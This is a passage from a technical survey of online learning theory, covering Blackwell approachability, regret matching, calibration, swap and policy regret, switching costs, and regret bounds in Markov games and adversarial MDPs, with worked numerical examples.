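1. The new average is ((t − 1)A + f)/t, so t × (new average − P) = (t − 1)(A − P) + (f − P).
2. The squared length of the right-hand side is (t − 1)²d(t − 1)² + |f − P|² + 2(t − 1)(A − P)·(f − P). The last term is zero or negative, because A and f are on opposite sides of the line through P.
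3. The distance from the new average to the target is at most its distance to P. Therefore t²d(t)² ≤ (t − 1)²d(t − 1)² + D².
4. Adding this up over T rounds gives T²d(T)² ≤ TD², so d(T) ≤ D/√T.

For the crew, D is about 1.2, so after 10,000 days the average is within about 0.012 of the target. This calculation uses the expected payoff in each round. If the crew actually tosses coins, the last term in step 2 is zero or negative only on average, and the bound applies to the expected squared distance. Regret is a special case, so the example of the coin-flipping experts shows that no strategy can improve on the 1/√T rate for all targets.

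If the player fails to force the payoff onto the correct side in m rounds, the strategy's bound grows by a factor of at most √(1 + 2m), as Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026) show in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*.

### Regret as a vector payoff

The projection strategy becomes a no-regret learner when the payoff vector has one component for each of N actions, equal to the learner's expected loss in the round minus that action's loss, and the target is the negative orthant, the set of vectors with no positive component. This target is approachable because a learner that knew the losses could play the best action, which would leave no component positive. When the average vector approaches the target, average regret against every action is at most zero in the limit, which is Hannan's theorem.

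The closest point of the target keeps the negative regrets and replaces the positive ones with zero. In step 4 the learner can then choose each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, a method called regret matching. Suppose the total regrets against three actions are 6, 2 and −5. The learner plays the actions with probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If their losses are 1, 0 and 1, the learner's expected loss is 0.75, so the regrets change by −0.25, 0.75 and −0.25. These changes cancel when weighted by the old positive regrets, since 6 × (−0.25) + 2 × 0.75 = 0. The same happens for any losses, so the payoff always lands on the right side of the line.

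Regret matching has no learning rate and doesn't need to know T. But its regret bound is √(TN), or 316 for ten actions and 10,000 rounds, compared with 107 for Hedge. In *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024) trace this gap to Euclidean distance, which adds the squares of all the positive regrets, although only the largest regret matters. Approachability algorithms that measure distance by the largest component recover the √(T ln N) rate.

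For internal regret, the vector has a component for every ordered pair of actions (i, j), equal to p(i) × (loss of i − loss of j), where p(i) is the probability of playing i. The target is again the negative orthant. It is approachable because a learner that knew the losses would play only the best action, and replacing that action with another would not reduce its loss.

The learner now needs probabilities that make the flow out of each action equal the flow into it, where the flow from i to j is p(i) times the positive regret for not having replaced i with j. These probabilities are a stationary distribution, as in Blum and Mansour's method. In the earlier six-round record with three actions, the only positive regrets are for not having replaced A with B, B with C and C with A. Each equals 1, so the learner would play each action with probability 1/3 in round seven. Internal regret is at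 most √(T(N − 1)), or 300 with ten actions and 10,000 rounds. Swap regret is then at most 949, compared with a bound of 339 for Blum and Mansour's method with Hedge.

In all these cases, every rule in the set of replacement rules, and every mixture of those rules, has a fixed point, meaning a mixed action that the rule leaves unchanged. Dann and colleagues show that this condition makes low regret against the set possible. A learner that plays a rule's fixed point has no regret against that rule in that round, whatever the losses are. The condition is also necessary if losses can point in every direction.

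Foster showed in 1999 that calibration can also be written as an approachability problem. Abernethy and colleagues use a version in which the forecaster announces a chance of rain of 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The vector has one component for each forecast, equal to the probability of announcing it times the gap between the outcome (1 or 0) and the forecast. The forecaster is nearly calibrated if the components, averaged over the days, are close to zero. The target is the set of vectors whose components' absolute values add up to at most 0.05. A forecaster that knew the chance of rain could announce the nearest value, which is never off by more than 0.05, so the target is approachable. As in Cover's example, the forecaster has to randomise, but it needs to mix at most two neighbouring forecasts each day. With forecasts spaced ε apart, the calibration error after T days exceeds ε/2 by at most order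 1/√(εT) on any sequence of weather.

### Converting one problem into the other

Abernethy and colleagues proved that approachability and regret minimisation are equivalent, because an algorithm for either can be used to solve the other. They study regret minimisation as online linear optimisation, where in each round the learner picks a point x from a bounded convex set K, then sees a vector f and loses the inner product f·x. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed point in K. Choosing among N experts is the case in which x is a list of N probabilities, one for each expert.

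One can turn an approachability algorithm into a no-regret learner by using the vector (f·x, −f) as the payoff, where x is the learner's choice from K and f is the loss vector. For any point z in K, the inner product of this payoff with (1, z) is f·x − f·z, the learner's regret against z in that round. The target is the set of vectors whose inner product with (1, z) is at most zero for every z in K.

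The conversion in the other direction is easiest to follow when the target is a cone, a set that contains every positive multiple of its members, such as the negative orthant. Farina (2021), in *Predictive Blackwell approachability*, describes it in his lecture notes. A no-regret algorithm chooses directions, and the player uses them to choose actions:

1. The algorithm proposes a direction θ of length at most 1 that has no positive inner product with any point of the target.
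2. The player plays a mixed action that guarantees θ·u ≤ 0, where u is the payoff vector. Blackwell's condition ensures that such an action exists.
3. The algorithm receives θ·u as its gain for the round.

The distance from the average payoff to the cone equals the largest average gain from any fixed direction. The algorithm that chooses the directions never has a positive gain, so this distance is at most its regret divided by T. Blackwell's strategy uses the direction from the closest point in the cone to the current average payoff, but any no-regret algorithm works. For a target that isn't a cone, Abernethy and colleagues add a coordinate that always equals 1 and use the cone generated by the enlarged target. This increases the bound by a constant factor.

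Farina uses this freedom to add predictions. If the player guesses each payoff vector u before the round, some algorithms keep the distance after T rounds below √(2 Σ|u − v|²)/T, where v is the guess. If payoffs and guesses have length at most 1, the bound after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.014 with no guesses (v = 0), 0.0014 if every guess is within 0.1 of the truth, and 0.028 however wrong the guesses are. A player can therefore use an unreliable model at limited risk.

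The conversion preserves regret that grows more slowly than T, but Dann and colleagues found that it doesn't always preserve the best possible rate. In their counterexample, the learner chooses among several ordinary experts and one extra option. The payoff vector contains only the regrets against the ordinary experts, calculated using only the probability that the learner places on them. The learner can stay in the target in every round by always choosing the extra option. But the conversion produces a regret problem with the constraints as experts, which is as hard as prediction with expert advice. Any algorithm for that problem has a worst-case regret of order √(T ln d), where d is the number of constraints.

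Dann and colleagues also give a conversion that always preserves the rate, but it leads to a wider class of regret problems, in which a replacement rule may produce something the learner can't play. Such rules arise when some regrets matter more than others. Suppose regret against action 1 counts double, and the learner plays two actions with probability ½ each. Doubling this regret is the same as comparing the learner with "probabilities" of 1.5 and −0.5. In this case, the problem goes away if the learner doubles all the losses and the rule for each action of normal weight moves only half of the probability to that action.

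Other problems in the wider class have no such remedy. Dann and colleagues consider only conversions made by linear transformations. These can turn a problem into an ordinary external regret problem only if any two of its rules differ by a constant, and swap regret doesn't meet this condition. Some problems can't even be converted into regret problems whose rules stay inside the action set. Approachability therefore seems more general than the standard kinds of regret when the exact rate matters.

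### Gradient equilibrium

In 2026 Lee and colleagues added gradient equilibrium to the list of equivalent problems. A learner reaches it if the gradients of its losses, each measured at the decision it made in that round, average out to zero over time. A zero gradient is the usual sign of an optimum when the loss function is fixed.

For example, a shop may want demand to exceed its stock on only 10% of days. A standard loss for this has a gradient of −0.9 on days when demand exceeds the stock level and 0.1 on other days, so the average gradient is zero exactly when 10% of days have a shortage. Gradient descent with a fixed step size η raises the level by 0.9η after a shortage and lowers it by 0.1η after any other day. The sum of the gradients is therefore the total change in the level divided by −η. If demand is always between 0 and 1, the level stays in or close to that interval, so the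 average gradient over T days shrinks like 1/T. With η = 0.1, the share of days with a shortage is within about 1.1 percentage points of 10% after 1,000 days, however demand varies within that interval.

This doesn't mean the stock levels are sensible. A shop that kept no stock one day in ten and far too much on the other nine would also be in gradient equilibrium, but its regret would be large. A learner can also have no regret without being in gradient equilibrium. If the loss always equals the decision, the gradient is always 1, so gradient equilibrium is impossible without limits on the decision. But a learner restricted to numbers between 0 and 1 has no regret if it always picks 0.

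The two goals are different, but an algorithm for either can be converted into an algorithm for the other. Lee and colleagues treat the negative gradient as a vector payoff and the single point 0 as the target. Blackwell's condition is then necessary and sufficient for gradient equilibrium. It holds, for instance, if the gradients are bounded and gradient descent never moves a decision that is already far from the origin further away. They also show how to solve any approachability problem with an algorithm for gradient equilibrium, and both conversions preserve the rate up to constant factors. For example, gradient descent with a fixed step size can be converted into no-regret learners that don't need to know T or the size of the losses.

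### Approachability for swap regret

When actions are points in a d-dimensional convex set, a natural set of replacement rules is all affine maps (a linear map plus a shift) from the set to itself. Regret against these rules is called linear swap regret. Standard methods have to search through the rules, which is computationally intractable for general sets. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026) avoid this search in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* by using a method that Bernstein and Shimkin proposed in 2015. The method only requires that the learner can find the best reply to a known loss.

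The payoff vector κ records every product of a component of the learner's action and a component of the loss, along with the loss itself. The target contains the vectors that result from best replies, and all their averages. The learner keeps a running sum U of the differences between its payoff vectors and points in the target. In each round:

1. It solves a zero-sum game in which the learner tries to make U·κ small and an imaginary opponent tries to make it large. The solution consists of an action p and a loss ℓ*.
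2. It finds the best reply to ℓ* and computes the payoff vector s for that pair. This vector is in the target.
3. It plays p, sees the actual loss, and adds κ − s to U.

If V is the value of the game, U·κ is at most V because of how the learner chose p, and U·s is at least V because ℓ* guarantees at least V against every reply. The inner product of U with the new difference, κ − s, is therefore at most zero. As in Blackwell's proof, the length of U grows only like √T, so the average payoff approaches the target at a rate of 1/√T.

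The regret that results from this distance depends on the shape of the action set. Anagnostides and colleagues first stretch the set, combined with its mirror image, until the largest ellipsoid that fits inside is a ball. The linear swap regret is then of order d√T. The best earlier bound for an efficient algorithm was of order d⁴√T, which is 1,000 times larger for d = 10, ignoring constants. The stretching may be slow if the set isn't given explicitly, but the learner only has to do it once.

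They also prove that for some sets no learner can do better than order d√T once T is at least of order d⁴. Their adversary splits the action into two parts. It uses the first part to push the learner towards many different points, and any learner that doesn't move has high regret in that part. But the more the learner moves, the more its moves reveal about which replacement would have helped in the second part.

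The algorithm also limits profile swap regret, a measure that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues introduced in 2025. They showed that a learner is safe from exploitation by a strategic opponent exactly when this regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. The algorithm can therefore protect a learner in large games, such as those played over trees, where ordinary swap regret takes too many rounds to reduce.

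### An agent with several goals

People often handle several goals by giving each a fixed weight and maximising the weighted total, but this can leave one goal with nothing. If the repair crew used a no-regret algorithm to maximise total repairs and the weather always favoured A, it would soon work in A nearly every day. The projection strategy instead adjusts the weights as the averages change, giving more weight to the goals that are furthest behind. The crew doesn't need to forecast the weather or decide how many repairs in A are worth one in B.

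The crew does have to choose an approachable target at the start. Suppose it aims for 0.4 in each town and the weather always favours A. Reaching 0.4 in A takes 40% of the days, and the other 60% produce only 0.3 in B. The crew's average never gets closer than about 0.09 to the target, so its total shortfall grows in proportion to T. Dann and colleagues note that this happens for every target that isn't approachable. Blackwell's theorem doesn't tell the crew what to aim for instead.

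A safe target can also be too low. If the weather favoured each town on half of the days, at random, the crew could average 0.375 in each town by tossing a coin. The strategy guarantees only the 1/3 that is possible in the worst case, and once the crew has reached its target, it has no reason to improve.

The crew must also know the payoff table to check whether a target is approachable. If bad weather cut output to a quarter instead of a half, no target above 0.2 in each town would be approachable, and a crew that relied on the old table would aim too high. Blackwell's theorem therefore removes the need for a correct model of which moves the opponent will make, but not of how those moves affect payoffs. The regret vector avoids this difficulty because its target is always approachable. It compares the learner's payoff with what its alternatives would have earned, so the target never requires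 more than the situation allows, but reaching it doesn't guarantee any fixed level of success.

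## What if the environment reacts to the learner's choices?

External regret and swap regret hold the losses fixed, so they suit weather forecasting, where the forecast doesn't affect the weather. They can be badly misleading when an opponent responds to the learner's choices.

The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose the learner's opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. Over 100 rounds, two simple learners would have these results:

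| Learner's move in every round | Learner's total | Best fixed move against the same opposing moves | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 104 | Defect, earning 104 | 0 |
| Cooperate | 300 | Defect, earning 500 | 200 |

The defector earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. Its opponent cooperated once and defected 99 times, and constant cooperation against those moves would have earned only 3, so the defector has no external regret. The cooperator faced 100 cooperative moves. With those moves held fixed, constant defection would have earned 500 instead of 300, so the cooperator's external regret is 200. External regret therefore ranks the learner that earned 104 above the one that earned 300, and swap regret does the same.

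Every no-regret learner ends up defecting in almost every round. Defecting scores at least 1 point more than cooperating against any move, so a learner's external regret is at least the number of times it cooperates. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret stays below about 294 on this payoff scale, so on average it cooperates fewer than 294 times. Tit-for-tat cooperates at most once more than the learner does, so Hedge scores at most about 11,200. Always cooperating would score 30,000.

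### Policy regret

Policy regret compares the learner with what would have happened if it had played differently from the start. Merhav and co-authors studied it in 2002 for learners with full information, and Arora, Dekel and Tewari gave it its name ten years later. Let L(t; x(1), ..., x(t)) be the loss in round t if the learner's actions so far are x(1), ..., x(t), and let X(1), ..., X(T) be the actions the learner actually took. Then

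external regret = Σ L(t; X(1), ..., X(t)) − min over y of Σ L(t; X(1), ..., X(t − 1), y),

policy regret = Σ L(t; X(1), ..., X(t)) − min over y of Σ L(t; y, ..., y).

The two definitions differ only in the last term, where external regret keeps the learner's real history and replaces only the current action, while policy regret replaces the whole history. They are equal if the adversary is oblivious, because past actions then have no effect on the current loss. In the example, the defector's policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196, and the cooperator's is 0.

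Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that when the adversary is adaptive, external regret describes an odd situation in which the adversary reacts to the actions the learner took while the learner secretly plays others. A learner can even lower its external regret by making its alternatives worse. If some action makes every option lose 1 in the next round, the learner can repeat that action forever. It then loses 1 in nearly every round, but its external regret stays constant because every alternative does too.

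*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible, so policy regret is not simply the stricter test. One example is a game against an opponent who plays tit-for-tat. A learner with low external regret rarely cooperates, so it earns about 1 a round and has a policy regret of about 2 a round. To earn 3 a round, a learner has to cooperate in at least about half of the rounds, which makes its external regret at least T/2 over T rounds.

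They argue that such conflicts are less likely when the opponent is also trying to do well for itself. Suppose both players use no-regret algorithms that are stable, meaning that changing the opponent's last few moves hardly changes the algorithm's next choice. Hedge is stable. Both players then have low policy regret as well as low external regret, because neither would have reacted much to a short deviation. The result doesn't cover tit-for-tat, which reacts fully to a single move.

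This result covers only reactions to the last m actions, where m is small compared with √T, so it may not reflect the effect of playing differently from the start. Suppose two hunters each earn 3 from hunting hare, 4 from hunting stag together and 0 from hunting stag alone. Two Hedge learners can settle on hare, and neither would gain by hunting stag for the last few rounds. But a hunter who had chosen stag in every round would have led a Hedge learner to hunt stag too, and would have earned nearly 4 a round.

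### Playing in blocks

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary, because an adversary with unlimited memory can let one early action determine all later losses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari therefore limit the adversary's memory. An adversary has memory m if the loss it assigns in each round depends only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. An oblivious adversary has memory 0, and tit-for-tat has memory 1.

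Against such an adversary, the learner can find out what constant play would earn by repeating an action for a while. Arora, Dekel and Tewari turn any bandit algorithm into one that does this:

1. Divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. At the start of each block, ask the bandit algorithm for an action and play it throughout the block.
3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average loss of the block, as if the block had been a single round.

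After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary remembers only the action the learner is now repeating, so the learner's losses are the same as if it had always played that action.

Playing in blocks changes the result against tit-for-tat. With 47 rounds in a block, a block of cooperation that follows a block of defection scores 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round, an average of 2.94. A block of defection that follows cooperation scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an average of 1.09. The algorithm therefore measures a higher average for cooperation, although defection has the higher payoff in each individual round.

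The policy regret has two main parts. If the bandit algorithm's regret over J rounds is C√J, its regret over T/τ blocks of τ rounds each is τ · C√(T/τ) = C√(Tτ). The learner also loses at most m at the start of each block, while the adversary is still reacting to the previous block, for a total of at most mT/τ. Longer blocks increase the first part and reduce the second. With τ proportional to T^(1/3), both are of order T^(2/3).

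For two actions, a million rounds and an adversary with memory 1, the method with Exp3 (the standard version of Hedge for bandit feedback) uses blocks of about 47 rounds. Its policy regret is at most about 42,700, or 4.3% of the number of rounds. The learner doesn't need to know the adversary's memory, m, although the bound grows with it. A learner that does know m can ignore the first m losses in each block, so the algorithm run on the blocks only has to handle oblivious adversaries. Blocks also work for versions of policy regret based on internal or swap regret.

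### Why switching costs are expensive

Playing in blocks wastes information, but even a cleverer learner can't get back to √T regret when there are switching costs. In this setting an oblivious adversary chooses the losses, and the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its action, as an investor pays a commission to sell one stock and buy another. The adversary has memory 1 because the extra loss depends on the previous action.

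With full information, a learner can easily limit the loss from switching experts. Against an oblivious adversary, a learner using the two-expert version of Hannan's method can draw its random head start, between −h and h, once and keep it. It then switches only when the lead crosses that number, which happens with probability at most 1/(2h) in each round. The switches therefore add at most T/(2h) to the earlier bound of h/4 + T/(2h). With h = 2√T, the total is at most √T, or 1,000 over a million rounds. Kalai and Vempala's Follow the Lazy Leader algorithm gives a guarantee of the same order for any number of experts.

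*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that the learner can't do as well with bandit feedback. In its proof, the learner chooses between two actions whose losses the adversary sets. The loss of the first follows a random walk with steps of typical size 1. The loss of the second is the same plus or minus T^(−1/3), which is 0.01 when T, the number of rounds, is a million.

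1. A learner that keeps playing one action sees only a random walk, which looks the same whether the action is the better or the worse one.
2. When the learner switches, the change in its loss includes the difference of 0.01, but random movement of size 1 hides it. Finding out which action is better takes about 1/0.01², or 10,000, switches.
3. If the learner makes that many switches, it pays about 10,000 for them. If it makes far fewer, it has to guess, and loses about 5,000 on average.

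Either way, the regret is of order T^(2/3). The argument depends on the random walk, because if the noise were independent from round to round, the learner could play each action for a long time, average out the noise and compare the two with a single switch. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that when losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a learner can keep its regret close to √T with only about ln ln T switches.

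A random walk drifts far outside the usual loss range of 0 to 1, so the result might have depended on unbounded losses. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) ruled this out with a "multi-scale" random walk. In an ordinary walk, each round's value is the previous round's value plus noise. In the multi-scale walk, noise is added to the value from an earlier round, whose number is found by changing the last 1 in the current round's binary number to 0. Round 12 (1100) builds on round 8 (1000), and round 13 (1101) builds on round 12. Over a million rounds, each value is then a sum of at most 20 noise terms, so with small enough noise the losses almost always stay between 0 and 1. The learner also gets only about 20 useful comparisons from each switch, so it still has to switch often. The regret with K actions is therefore at least of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3)/ln T.

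Dekel and colleagues also show that a bandit algorithm with regret of order √T, such as Exp3, can be forced to switch actions in a constant share of the rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so a learner can't have both the lowest regret and few switches.

Gan's *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (November 2026) showed that, up to constant factors, the optimal regret is K^(1/3) T^(2/3)/(ln(T/K))^(2/3) when T is much larger than K. Simple blocks therefore give about 5.6 times the optimal regret for two actions and a million rounds, ignoring constants. Gan's learner switches at random times inside each block and compares the average losses over 1, 2, 4 and more rounds on either side of a switch. Losses close to the switch enter every comparison, so they count most.

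### What full information doesn't show

Full information removes the difficulty of switching costs, but not of bounded memory in general. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues construct an adversary with memory 2 that gives every action the same loss in the current round. That loss is the one the learner would have incurred in the previous round of the bandit game, including the switching cost. Because the losses are identical, seeing all of them gives the learner no more information than seeing one. The learner would need to know what its losses would have been if it had acted differently earlier, and full information doesn't include that.

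The table gives the rate at which policy regret must grow, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| What the losses depend on | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Current action only | √T | √T |
| Current action, plus a cost for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| A fixed number (at least 2) of past actions | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| All past actions | T | T |

For memory 1 with full information, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues could only show that regret grows at a rate between √T and T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

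### Opponents in Markov games

So far the learner has competed only with constant actions. In a Markov game, an MDP with two or more players whose actions jointly determine the rewards and the next state, the natural competitors are policies. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies games with many episodes of fixed length. The learner chooses a policy for each episode, and the opponent responds with its own policy. For instance, a government sets tax rates, and citizens may respond by moving elsewhere. Policy regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy, taking into account how the opponent would have responded to that policy.

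Besides unlimited memory, Nguyen-Tang and Arora identify two obstacles:

- If the opponent's way of responding can change arbitrarily between episodes, the learner may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. This is true even if the opponent ignores the learner's policy.
- If the opponent always responds in the same way, but the response to each policy can be anything, the learner may have to try every policy. With two actions, ten states and five steps, there are 2^50 deterministic policies, or about 10^15.

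The second obstacle is that the opponent may respond quite differently to two nearly identical policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is *consistent*, meaning that if two of the learner's policies agree in some state at some step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. In the example, the learner then needs to learn only 100 responses, one for each combination of step, state and action. If the opponent is also stationary and has bounded memory, policy regret grows like √T. When the opponent remembers several episodes, the learner must change its policy only rarely, for the same reason that it plays in blocks in the simpler problem.

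The better rate depends on stronger assumptions. The opponent's response rule must never change, so that what the learner observes under one policy helps it predict the response to others. The learner must also know a class of probability distributions that contains the opponent's responses, which is again realizability, applied to the opponent's behaviour. The method still has the computational problem, since it has to search through the exponentially large set of policies.

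Nguyen-Tang and Arora defend consistency by saying that a self-interested opponent has no reason to respond arbitrarily. That seems right, but consistency also rules out some sensible responses, because a good reply in one state often depends on what the learner will do later. For example, a guard deciding which road to watch cares where the learner will turn at the next junction, and may act differently now if the learner's later steps differ. Nguyen-Tang and Arora allow approximate consistency, but any fixed amount of inconsistency adds a term proportional to T.

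Later work has weakened some of these conditions. *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) extends the √T rate to games that are too large for a table of states and actions. Its condition limits how often a model that fits all earlier observations can still be badly wrong about a new one. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains the same rate when the players see only part of the state. It requires that a small change in the learner's policy, as the opponent would perceive it, cause only a small change in the opponent's response. The result also covers opponents whose memory is unlimited but fades geometrically. The learner keeps one policy for each period and ends the period early if the data contradict the model behind that policy.

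### Repeated policy regret

In a repeated game, constant actions are often weak competitors because a good strategy may itself need to react. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, define repeated policy regret for this case. Each player has a strategy that maps the history of play to probabilities of actions. If J(a, b) is the learner's total expected loss when it uses the strategies a and its opponents use b, then

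repeated policy regret = J(learner's strategies, b) − min over a in C of J(a, b),

where C is the set of strategies allowed as competitors, and a may change from round to round. The definition keeps the opponents' rules for responding fixed and lets their moves change.

Suppose both players use tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma above. They cooperate for 100 rounds and earn 300 each. Each player's external regret is 200. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 302, so repeated policy regret is at most 2.

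Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that low repeated policy regret is impossible in general unless the competing strategies change little in total over time and both they and the opponents have imperfect memory. Limiting memory to the last m rounds isn't enough, because players can use their own moves to carry information forward. For example, a player who defects whenever anyone defected in the previous round remembers only one round, but will defect forever after a single defection.

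One approach to reactive environments is to assume that the influence of the past fades. If two histories agree on the last k rounds, the environment's probabilities of taking any given action after them may differ by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(k+1)), for some constant γ below 1. Exact tit-for-tat violates this condition because it defects with probability 0 after some histories and 1 after others. A noisy tit-for-tat that copies the learner's last move with probability 0.9 satisfies it with γ = 8/9.

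With fading memory, low repeated policy regret is achievable in principle, but only with an oracle that can solve hard non-convex optimisation problems. The two more practical methods need further restrictions:

- One method uses gradient descent to reduce a local version of the regret, which counts what the learner could gain by changing its strategy in one round at a time. For two players, its guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8. With two actions, an opponent that cooperates half the time after one history can then cooperate at most about 56% of the time after any other.
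- The other method treats the recent history as the state of a Markov game. It requires opponents that change their strategies slowly, and the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the history. With two players, two actions each and a memory of ten rounds, there are about a million states.

The first restriction excludes most of the strong reactions that make the prisoner's dilemma interesting. Still, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues report experiments in which learners that minimise these kinds of regret reach more cooperative outcomes in games such as the stag hunt.

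### When the learner barely affects the whole

All these guarantees require assumptions about how the environment reacts, but a learner can keep external regret low without any. In the prisoner's dilemma, low external regret ensures an average payoff of nearly 1 a round against every opponent, and 1 is the most a player can get against an opponent who always defects. External regret also remains a good measure when the learner has too little influence to affect the environment, as in Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' example of an investor whose trades have no measurable effect on the market.

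The defence can be made exact. Policy regret against a constant action y equals external regret against y plus

Σ [L(t; X(1), ..., X(t − 1), y) − L(t; y, ..., y)].

This sum measures how much the learner's past actions changed the loss of y. If it is at most D for every y, policy regret is at most external regret plus D. Suppose an investor uses Hedge to choose one of ten stocks each day for 10,000 days, and past trades change each day's losses by at most 0.001. Then D is 10, so Hedge's bound of 107 on external regret gives a bound of 117 on policy regret. For the defector facing tit-for-tat, external regret against cooperation is −101 and the sum is 297, so policy regret is 196.

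*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) builds on the same idea, letting the adversary remember everything but limiting the total size of its reactions to order √T. This differs from bounding the adversary's memory. An adversary with switching costs remembers only one action, but its reactions can add up to more than the limit. A market may respond to trades from years ago, but by amounts too small to matter.

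Whether a learner is too small to affect its environment depends on how many others use the same method. One driver who takes a different road hardly changes the traffic, so that driver can reasonably treat yesterday's travel times as given. A navigation service that directs 100,000 drivers can't, because if it sends them all to the road that was fastest yesterday, that road will be slow today.

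## Does the framework extend to planning over many steps?

Expert algorithms can be applied to planning by treating every policy as an expert. Suppose a task repeats for T episodes of H steps each, always starting from the same state, and the learner incurs a loss between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner knows how its actions lead from one state to the next. The losses may change arbitrarily between episodes, but after each episode the learner sees the loss of every action in every state. Each episode then works like one round of the expert protocol, because the reset prevents choices in earlier episodes from affecting the current one, and the learner can use the known dynamics to calculate what any other policy would have lost.

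With S states and A actions, a deterministic policy picks an action for every state at every step, so there are A^(SH) policies. With 10 states, 10 steps and 5 actions, that makes 5^100, or about 8 × 10^69. Hedge's regret depends only on the logarithm of this number, SH ln A, which is about 161. An episode's loss is at most H, so the regret is at most

H√((T/2) SH ln A).

Over 10,000 episodes this is about 8,970, or 0.9 per episode, where the largest possible loss is 10.

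### One expert algorithm per state

The regret is acceptable, but no computer could store 8 × 10^69 weights. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) instead runs a separate expert algorithm in each state, with the actions as its experts. In the example with resets, this takes one copy of Hedge for each state and step, or 500 weights in all.

The copies can't judge an action by its immediate loss, because a cheap action may lead to an expensive state. Each copy instead uses the action's expected loss over the rest of the episode, assuming that the learner takes the action now and then follows its current policy. As *Relax but stay in control* (2013) points out, the feedback to each copy therefore depends on the choices of all the others. The regret still stays low, for the following reasons:

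1. Take any competing policy. The learner's expected loss in an episode exceeds that policy's by a sum with one term for each step. Each term is the gap between the learner's choice and the competitor's choice, by the measure above, averaged over the states that the competitor would visit.
2. Hedge limits the total gap in each state to the range of the losses times √((T/2) ln A). With h steps left, the range is h.
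3. The dynamics are fixed, so the competitor visits each state with the same probability in every episode. The average of the gaps at each step is therefore no larger than the bound for a single state.

The ranges 10, 9, ..., 1 add up to 55, so over 10,000 episodes the regret is at most 55 times roughly 90, or about 4,930. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, and here it is smaller than the bound for Hedge on the full list of policies.

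The method of Even-Dar and colleagues also doesn't need resets. Their learner acts in one long run, and the rewards can change after every step. For example, a shop manager decides each week how much stock to order. The manager has a model of demand, but prices and storage costs change unpredictably. Today's stock depends on past orders, so a new ordering policy doesn't start with the stock it would have produced itself.

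To deal with this, Even-Dar and colleagues assume that the process has a mixing time τ, meaning that under any policy, the difference between two probability distributions over the current state shrinks by a factor of at least e^(1/τ) with each step. With τ = 10, less than 1% of the difference is left after 50 steps. Hedge also changes its probabilities slowly, so the learner's state is always distributed almost as if it had followed its current policy from the start. The regret grows like √T, with a factor that depends on τ and the logarithm of the number of actions. *Online learning with dynamics* (2020) obtains the same √T rate from a more general theory of games with states.

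The mixing assumption excludes irreversible mistakes, since it requires the effect of every action to fade. The adversary also can't make the rewards depend on the states the learner reaches.

No algorithm can guarantee lower regret when planning over many steps than in ordinary prediction with expert advice. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) shows this with a tree in which the learner takes one of A actions at each of H steps. The first n actions lead to one of A^n branches, and that branch's losses apply to the remaining H − n steps. Choosing a branch is therefore an expert problem with A^n experts. With two actions, ten steps to choose a branch and ten remaining steps, there are 1,024 experts with losses of up to 10 per episode. If those losses are coin flips, any algorithm has an expected regret of about 1,600 over 10,000 episodes.

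### Seeing only the path taken

If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, it can't calculate what other policies would have lost. It may also see losses only for the actions it took. A standard bandit algorithm would then treat each policy as a separate option and have to try them all.

As long as the dynamics are fixed, a learner does not need to evaluate each policy separately. Every visit to a state gives information about all the policies that pass through it, just as each observed loss in a bandit problem with expert advice helps evaluate many experts. Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues (2026) share data between policies in this way in *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms*. In tree-shaped problems, their algorithms need only polynomial memory, and their regret bound sums over the leaves of the tree instead of over policies.

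*Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) bounds the regret when losses change arbitrarily but the dynamics stay fixed. Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, the bound is of order √(HS(H + A)T) when the learner knows the dynamics and HS√(AT) when it doesn't. Here S counts each step's states separately, so S = 100 in the example. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret falls below 1 per episode after about 15,000 episodes with known dynamics and about 13 million with unknown dynamics. The second figure includes a smaller term that doesn't grow with T.

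### Following an expert for long enough

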